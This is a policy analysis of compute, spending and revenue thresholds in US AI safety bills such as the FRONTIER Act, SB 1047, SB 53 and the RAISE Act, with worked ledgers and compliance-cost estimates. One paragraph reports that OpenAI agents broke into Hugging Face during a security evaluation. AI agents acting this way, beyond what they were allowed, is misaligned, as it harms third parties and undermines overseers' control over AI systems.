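The bill expressly counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer that has spent $970 million could enter the large tier by spending another $40 million on protecting its model weights from theft. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering images of child abuse out of training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests.

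The exemption gives companies a motive to relabel ordinary research as safety research, so Casper and colleagues would require an auditable justification that each exempt activity doesn't also make the model more capable. This is difficult to show for many tests, because developers use the results to improve the next version.

Exempting security and safety spending would also rarely change which companies the bill covers. If that spending is 10% of a developer's budget, the exemption matters only while total spending is between $1 billion and $1.11 billion. A developer whose spending quadruples each year, as Josh You estimates Anthropic's compute does, would pass through that range in about a month. The bill's simpler rule is therefore defensible, though a company with flat spending just below the threshold would still have a reason to spend less on security.

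### Whether to require both spending and revenue

A developer reaches the bill's upper tiers only if it passes both the spending test and the revenue test. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, generally supports the bill but calls this a loophole. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything and still not be a "large" developer, let alone a "very large" one, because the "large" tier requires $50 million in revenue. King would apply the highest tier to any developer that passes either test.

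That change would bring in some unlikely companies. The table assumes that each company has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Company, over 36 months | Bill as written | King's change | Spending alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: $12 billion on AI, no revenue | Lowest tier | Very large | Very large |
| Bank: $300 million on AI, $60 billion revenue | Lowest tier | Very large | Lowest tier |
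| Startup: $1.2 billion on AI, $60 million revenue | Large | Large | Large |
| Established developer: $12 billion on AI, $30 billion revenue | Very large | Very large | Very large |

King's version covers the laboratory but subjects the bank to the same scrutiny as the world's leading developers. Dropping the revenue test would also cover the laboratory, without changing how the bank is treated. A company with $10 billion to spend on AI can pay for an assessment, so the main argument for keeping the test, that it protects companies that can't afford to comply, does not apply to such a company.

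Casper and colleagues also favour independent thresholds, but for cost and compute, which a developer can trade against each other. Each threshold also gives some protection if the developer miscounts or falsifies the other figure. Revenue isn't an input to a model, so their argument doesn't support King's version. It does apply to the condition, which King keeps, that a company's spending doesn't count until it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

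### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise any of them, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. Only Congress could set them lower than the figures in the statute, so developers can be sure that an official won't extend the law to smaller companies. SB 1047 similarly let only the legislature change its dollar figures.

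The power is poorly suited to the instructions that come with it. The Under Secretary must aim each threshold at the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and chips. Inflation is a reason to raise the dollar figures, but these advances are reasons to lower a threshold, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations and cheaper chips let it do so for less money. An official who concluded that 3 × 10^25 operations had become enough to build a dangerous model could publish that finding but could not lower the threshold in response.

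Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds every three to six months and don't limit changes to one direction. That pace might be too fast for a developer planning a year-long project, although the bill's 180-day minimum wait before any change takes effect would help. King wants the Under Secretary to be able to lower the compute threshold as well. Another option he suggests is covering any model that scores high enough on tests chosen by the Department of Commerce.

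The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself, and that the Act cites improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. An earlier version would have let the state's attorney general redefine which developers the law covered, but the September amendments removed that power and instead had the Department of Technology advise the legislature.

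Ball and Ramakrishnan expect company thresholds to need fewer changes than model thresholds, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology. This is plausible for the spending figures, but the argument doesn't apply to the threshold of 10^26 operations, which the FRONTIER Act keeps as the condition for everything else.

### When models stay below 10^26 operations

Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations also weakens the company tests. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act apply only to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model using more than that. A company that spent $12 billion, earned $6 billion and released some of the world's strongest models would have no duties under any of the three if each model used 9 × 10^25 operations.

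Anthropic is probably not in that position. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations and that several of its Opus models used fewer. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer because of the larger models, but the laws don't require reports on those Opus models. The FRONTIER Act's risk framework likewise has to cover only a developer's frontier models, so a company test can bring a developer under the law without covering all of its capable models.

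According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research. He thinks regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

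McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 operations had left a recent incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation that the independent evaluator METR later investigated. When the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced it that month, Representative Erin Houchin cited what appears to be the same incident as exactly the kind that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But if McCandlish is right about the threshold, her bill would not have required OpenAI to report it.

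Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two. He can't be certain, because other laboratories keep their compute secret. Still, a company is more credible when it asks for a rule that it expects to burden itself heavily rather than mainly its rivals.

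A legislature could drop the threshold for the number of operations and rely on spending alone. Under the FRONTIER Act's broad definition of AI, a spending test would then cover a carmaker that had spent $1 billion on self-driving software and never trained a general-purpose model. The operations threshold currently excludes such companies. To avoid covering them, Congress could narrow the definition, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause does, or keep the threshold but lower it to 10^25 operations for companies that pass the spending test. The lower threshold would still exclude most carmakers and would cover many of the models that 10^26 misses.

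## Unclear definitions and small developers

Opponents of cost thresholds argue that unclear accounting does most harm to the companies that the thresholds are supposed to spare. Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The law doesn't make clear which expenses count as the cost of training.
2. A company near the threshold therefore can't tell whether the law applies to it.
3. Finding out takes lawyers and accountants, who cost roughly the same whatever the company's size.
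4. The burden is therefore heavier, relative to its budget, for a small company, which may respond by training a smaller model or moving to another state.

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act left important questions open, such as how to treat failed runs. But these questions burden a small company only if it is close enough to the threshold for the answers to matter.

### What the critics said

Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, came closest to making the whole argument in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). He asked whether the cost of training includes datasets, researchers' salaries, earlier runs, human feedback and a base model that someone else trained. He described these as "open questions without clear answers" and said that leaving startups and academics to settle them would place a "massive burden" on small teams. He said large companies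 with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" would shape the definitions to suit themselves, while most startups would have to relocate. He called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation".

By the time he said this, in June 2024, the bill already counted only the cost of compute, which answered three of his five questions. He was right that it was unclear how the bill treated earlier runs, and base models also raised real difficulties.

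Midha also mistakenly predicted that the threshold would soon cover many more developers, because better algorithms would let models match the abilities of a 10^26-operation model with far fewer operations. A developer that needs fewer operations is less likely to reach 10^26, as Anthropic's 2026 models show. Cheaper chips could bring smaller companies up to 10^26, but the $100 million condition would have excluded them. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) gives this as the reason legislators added the condition.

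Most other complaints about vagueness were not about cost. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* called the bill "strategically ambiguous" and predicted that developers would leave California, but the ambiguity it described was in the definition of critical harm. A study for the bill's opponents predicted that much of the state's AI industry would close or leave. According to CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024), the study based its concern on uncertainty about liability.

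AI Alliance's *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses* made a similar complaint about New York's bill. It warned of "extreme legal uncertainty" for developers of open models, who couldn't predict what a court would consider an "unreasonable risk". A precise list of training expenses would not have addressed the complaints of any of these three critics.

Jack Clark of Anthropic, who generally supports regulation, may have been making a point closer to Midha's. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quotes him calling the Act "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions" and links this criticism to worries about smaller developers. Clark doesn't name the definitions in the quotation.

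The AI Alliance also objected that the Act exempted some smaller developers however risky their models were, and so penalised American companies for what they spent on compute. A law can exempt too many small companies and still frighten others away, but this objection makes it harder to present the Act as mainly a burden on small developers.

Moving to another state would not have helped much. The AI Alliance itself said the Act applied to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in New York State", so a company that moved its researchers to New Jersey would also have had to give up its New York customers to escape the Act. Andreessen Horowitz cited Apple and Meta, which had announced that they would not offer some AI models in the European Union. This is evidence that companies sometimes withhold products from strict jurisdictions, but because both companies are enormous, it is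 little evidence of how startups behave.

### How many companies were near the threshold

The bills' supporters replied that small companies would not have to interpret the definitions. Brookings said SB 1047 targeted "the most well-resourced developers", and called the idea that it applied directly to startups and academics perhaps the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in his *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill had no direct effect on "all but a handful of startups", and offered to bet against anyone who expected startups to leave California because of it.

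The opponents' own figures support this reply. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the American venture capital association, warned of an "outsized impact" on small teams. It also reported that over 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each. The typical startup had probably raised much less, because a few very large companies pull up the average. Most of these companies could not have spent $100 million on training a model even if they had used all their money.

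Andreessen Horowitz warned that the number of models above SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would at least triple within a year. It counted three models already trained with that much compute: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. None came from a small company, and the additional models could come from the same few developers.

A federal estimate is similar. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies with very large models or computing clusters. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the bureau's estimate that the rule would affect "between zero and 15 companies". The bureau had no stake in the argument over SB 1047, so its estimate is better evidence than either side's letters.

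Over 140 companies in fields such as healthcare and finance signed a letter against SB 1047 from the startup investor Y Combinator, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Wiener's page on the California Senate website described models that met the bill's threshold as substantially more powerful than any existing at the time. If that was right, none of the signatories had a model that met the threshold. Some critics seem to have accepted that startups could not build such models without concluding that the bill would not cover startups. Gradient Flow's *The Case Against SB 1047* explained that models of the size the bill covered were "achievable only by the largest tech companies", then said the bill would impose high compliance costs on startups.

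Brookings was less convincing about fine-tuning. It accused Andreessen Horowitz of misreading the bill when the firm wrote that fine-tuned models could fall under it regardless of cost, but the firm wrote that before Wiener added the $10 million minimum. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* raised a related worry that a new state office could lower the operations threshold for fine-tuning at will, so that "even small teams" might have to hire an auditor. The August amendments addressed both complaints by adding the minimum and removing the office.

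The reply that only a handful of companies were near the threshold also depends on counting training costs narrowly. If a law counted experiments as well as final runs but didn't explain how to divide their cost among models, a company like MiniMax would have a real problem, and more companies will face it as budgets grow.

Most small companies can still quickly confirm that they fall below the $100 million threshold. If a company's total spending is less than $100 million, which it can check from its bank statements, no definition based on its own spending can put it over. Uncertainty remains only for companies that have spent more than $100 million in total but may have spent less on what the law counts, and for companies that build on another company's model under a law that counts the original developer's costs.

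### One company's ledger

Suppose a company with about 80 employees takes an open-weight model that cost its maker $60 million and trains it further. The company spends $138 million of its own, including the value of employees' shares, so the quick test doesn't help.

| Expense | Amount | Running total | What the company must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $20 million | $20 million | Chip-hours and a market price |
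| Experiments and failed runs | $60 million | $80 million | Which jobs were for this model |
| Data and human feedback | $18 million | $98 million | How much of each contract was for this model |
| Cash pay | $25 million | $123 million | How staff divided their time |
| Shares | $15 million | $138 million | Their value when granted |
| Open base model | $60 million | $198 million | What its maker spent |

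The company's total is $98 million without cash pay and $123 million with it. Counting just over $2 million of the $25 million in pay would put the company over a $100 million threshold, so it wouldn't need careful time records. It would need to know whether the legislature meant to count pay at all, which the legislature could make clear in one sentence of the statute.

Imprecise measurement matters more if the law counts compute and data but not pay. The $80 million of compute is 40 million chip-hours at $2 each. At $2.05, the total including data reaches $100 million. At $2.74, the price of actual H100 rentals in October 2026, the compute alone costs $110 million. A lawyer couldn't tell this company whether it was above the threshold until someone specified which price to use.

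A law that requires both 10^26 operations and $100 million would leave the company out on any of the following counts, so nobody would have to decide whether salaries are a training cost. At $2 a chip-hour and 40% utilisation, in 16-bit arithmetic on H100s, the final run takes about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Including the base model brings the total to 5.7 × 10^25, if its $60 million paid for compute at the same price and efficiency. Including every experiment as well brings it to just under 10^26, assuming the experiments used the chips as efficiently as the final run did.

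With 8-bit arithmetic, the same money could buy twice as many operations. The final run would use 2.8 × 10^25 operations, or 1.1 × 10^26 with the base model included. If the base model's operations count under SB 53, the company would become a frontier developer after a $20 million run, though it would have only the lighter duties unless its revenue exceeded $500 million. A law with both the compute and cost conditions would still exempt it, because the two runs together cost $80 million.

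Europe's one-third test would be a bigger concern for this company, because its $20 million run is exactly a third of the base model's $60 million. At 41% utilisation instead of 40%, the run would exceed the threshold, and the company would have to estimate the base model's figure from whatever its maker had published. The second step of the critics' argument therefore holds here, even though the threshold isn't set in dollars. The consequences are milder than critics of the American bills feared, because the company would have duties only for its own modification.

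### Who does the counting

SB 1047 used a cost "reasonably assessed by the developer", and the RAISE Act had a similar rule. This wording partly protects a company near the threshold. Neither text required the company to get approval before training, or to file its calculation if it was below the threshold. If the state later disagreed, the attorney general would normally have had to show that the assessment was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that a different method gives a higher figure.

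The wording also creates a risk, because a court would judge the developer's assessment later, probably after something had gone wrong. A large developer can pay for a detailed legal opinion before training, but a small one may comply just in case or abandon the larger run. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz conceded that the price test "adds slightly to complexity", since a company had to know the market price of compute to find the exact threshold.

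The fine for a mistake would have depended on the bill. SB 1047 capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the training compute. For the company in the ledger, that is $2 million if only the final run counts and $8 million if all $80 million does. Under the final text, the state could generally seek such fines only after actual harm or an imminent threat. The original RAISE Act's maximum was a fixed $10 million, which is half the cost of the company's final run but only 2% of a $500 million run, so it could have burdened smaller developers much more than California's percentage.

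Casper and colleagues would keep self-assessment but make it more structured. They would let developers estimate whatever they can't measure. They compare this to financial accounting, where companies routinely estimate the "fair value" of assets that have no market price. Regulators could publish approved methods, acceptable margins of error and templates for the paperwork. Each developer would include its estimates in the itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose.

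Templates would help small companies most, since large ones can afford to design their own methods. A margin of error is less useful near a threshold. If a company reports $98 million and the margin is 10%, the true figure could be about $108 million. For the margin to help the company, the law would also have to specify that its documented best estimate determines which side of the threshold it falls on.

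Casper and colleagues don't say whether companies below the threshold would have to file a report. If so, the requirement would apply to the companies the threshold is meant to exempt. Suppose a full report costs $250,000 and 200 companies must file one so that a regulator can identify the ten above the $100 million threshold. The other 190 would spend a total of $47.5 million to prove that the law doesn't apply to them.

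A rough first count would avoid most of this expense. A company could total its compute and data bills without dividing them among models, and prepare an itemised report only if the total exceeded, say, half the threshold. The company in the ledger, which spent $138 million, would have to prepare the itemised report, at a cost of about 0.2% of that sum. The five-person firm that paid $50,000 to adapt an open model would only have to keep its receipts.

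Another drawback of itemised reports is that they would reveal how much a company spends on experiments and what data it buys, which its rivals would like to know. Andreessen Horowitz complained that competitors could obtain the information in SB 1047's audit reports through a simple public records request. The August amendments exempted some confidential material from disclosure, and a law requiring cost reports would need a similar exemption.

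### What compliance would cost

Estimates of the cost of obeying AI laws are scarce and unreliable, and they mostly concern companies that the laws cover. A company that only has to find out whether a law applies to it should pay much less.

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposed reports would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* divides this among 15 companies and gets 333 hours each. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the bureau that its estimate was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, estimated the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company.

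The bureau's estimate may well be too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* cites a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) of 200 official paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on the judgment of individual staff. But the trade groups represent companies that would prefer not to file reports.

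The same post also asks three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours, and reports that they "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than official sources did. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* applies a similar method to the RAISE Act, but describes the earlier estimates as often close to the official figures, with higher costs in later years. A separate document generated with Anthropic's Claude, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, estimates 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 in each later year. These are guesses by language models with no data from real companies, so they are useful only as a rough check.

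Mowshowitz used a prediction market, where traders gave an 81% chance that a yearly SB 1047 audit would be available for less than $500,000. He admitted that very few people had traded on it.

The table prices each hour at $100.61, the rate for lawyers in a California government study of privacy rules. Outside lawyers can charge many times that.

| Estimate | Cost per company | Share of a $100 million model |
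|---|---|---|
| BIS reports, official estimate | $34,000 a year | 0.03% |
| BIS reports, Wan's estimate | $570,000–$815,500 a year | 0.6–0.8% |
| RAISE Act, Claude's estimate | $211,000–$282,000 in the first year | 0.2–0.3% |
| SB 1047 audit, prediction market | Probably under $500,000 a year | Under 0.5% |

Even if outside lawyers did all 2,800 hours of compliance work at $1,000 an hour, the cost would be $2.8 million, or 2.8% of the cost of a $100 million model. This supports the view in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that compliance would be "a small fraction of the overall cost of development" for companies above a compute threshold.

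The critics are still right that such costs are regressive. An $800,000 bill is 0.8% of the cost of a $100 million model and 0.08% of the cost of a $1 billion one. Audit costs for American listed companies follow the same pattern. Companies above a certain size must pay an outside auditor to check their financial controls, and the GAO reported in 2025 that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. It also found that larger companies paid more in total, but the cost was a heavier burden on smaller ones.

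None of these estimates includes delay or the risk of a lawsuit, which could easily cost a startup more than the paperwork. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that even well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on compute and have little left for lawyers, but a company that can spend $100 million on compute for one model can usually find another 1% for compliance.

### How companies behave near other thresholds

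Companies change their behaviour to stay below legal thresholds. In France, many labour laws, including a requirement to set up a works council, begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50.

The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used this pattern in a 2016 article in the *American Economic Review* to estimate what the rules cost. They took data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and modelled how many firms of each size there would have been without the rules. They inferred from the surplus just below 50 and the shortage above it that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

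American companies similarly limit their public float, the value of shares held by outside investors, because several disclosure and audit rules apply only above a set float, such as $75 million. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu found unusually many companies just below these thresholds. Based on how far companies went to stay below them, they estimated that the rules together cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value.

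In an earlier study, Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman examined how companies kept their float down after Congress tightened audit rules in 2002. Compared with similar companies, those with an exemption to protect invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and announced more bad news.

This evidence supports the last step of the critics' argument, that companies will give up some growth to avoid a costly rule, but not the claim that unclear definitions are the cause. A headcount of 50 and a float of $75 million are both fairly clear thresholds, and companies can stay just below a threshold only if they know where it is. A clearer definition of training cost might therefore lead to more of this behaviour.

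Richard Craswell and John Calfee argued in a 1986 article that uncertainty about a legal standard can make people too cautious or not cautious enough. A company that might be just over the threshold may comply to be safe, or it may take a chance because the state would struggle to prove that its figure was unreasonable. A small company with nervous investors seems more likely to comply, and a large one with good lawyers seems more likely to take the chance. If that is right, vagueness favours large developers, mostly because it gives them room to report low figures.

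Firms that assess their own size may also understate it. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier, writing for the French national statistics institute in 2010, found that the drop at 50 employees was much sharper in tax returns, where firms reported their own headcount, than in payroll records. Some firms that reported 49 employees probably had more. AI developers would have at least as much freedom in reporting training costs, because dividing the cost of experiments among models takes more judgment than counting staff.

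The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to AI, because growth is much faster. A firm that grows by 3% a year takes about 21 months to go from 5% below a threshold to the threshold. One whose spending quadruples every year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, takes about two weeks. Model budgets also rise in large steps, so a developer may follow a $30 million model with a $120 million one and never have a budget near the threshold. An AI developer that stops at $95 million when its rivals spend $300 million may also lose its customers, whereas a French firm loses little by not hiring a fiftieth employee.

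A threshold for a single model is also easier to avoid because the developer only has to limit one training run, whereas a French employer has to limit the whole company. A developer that has planned a $104 million run can bring it under $100 million by ending training 4% early, and the model will hardly be worse.
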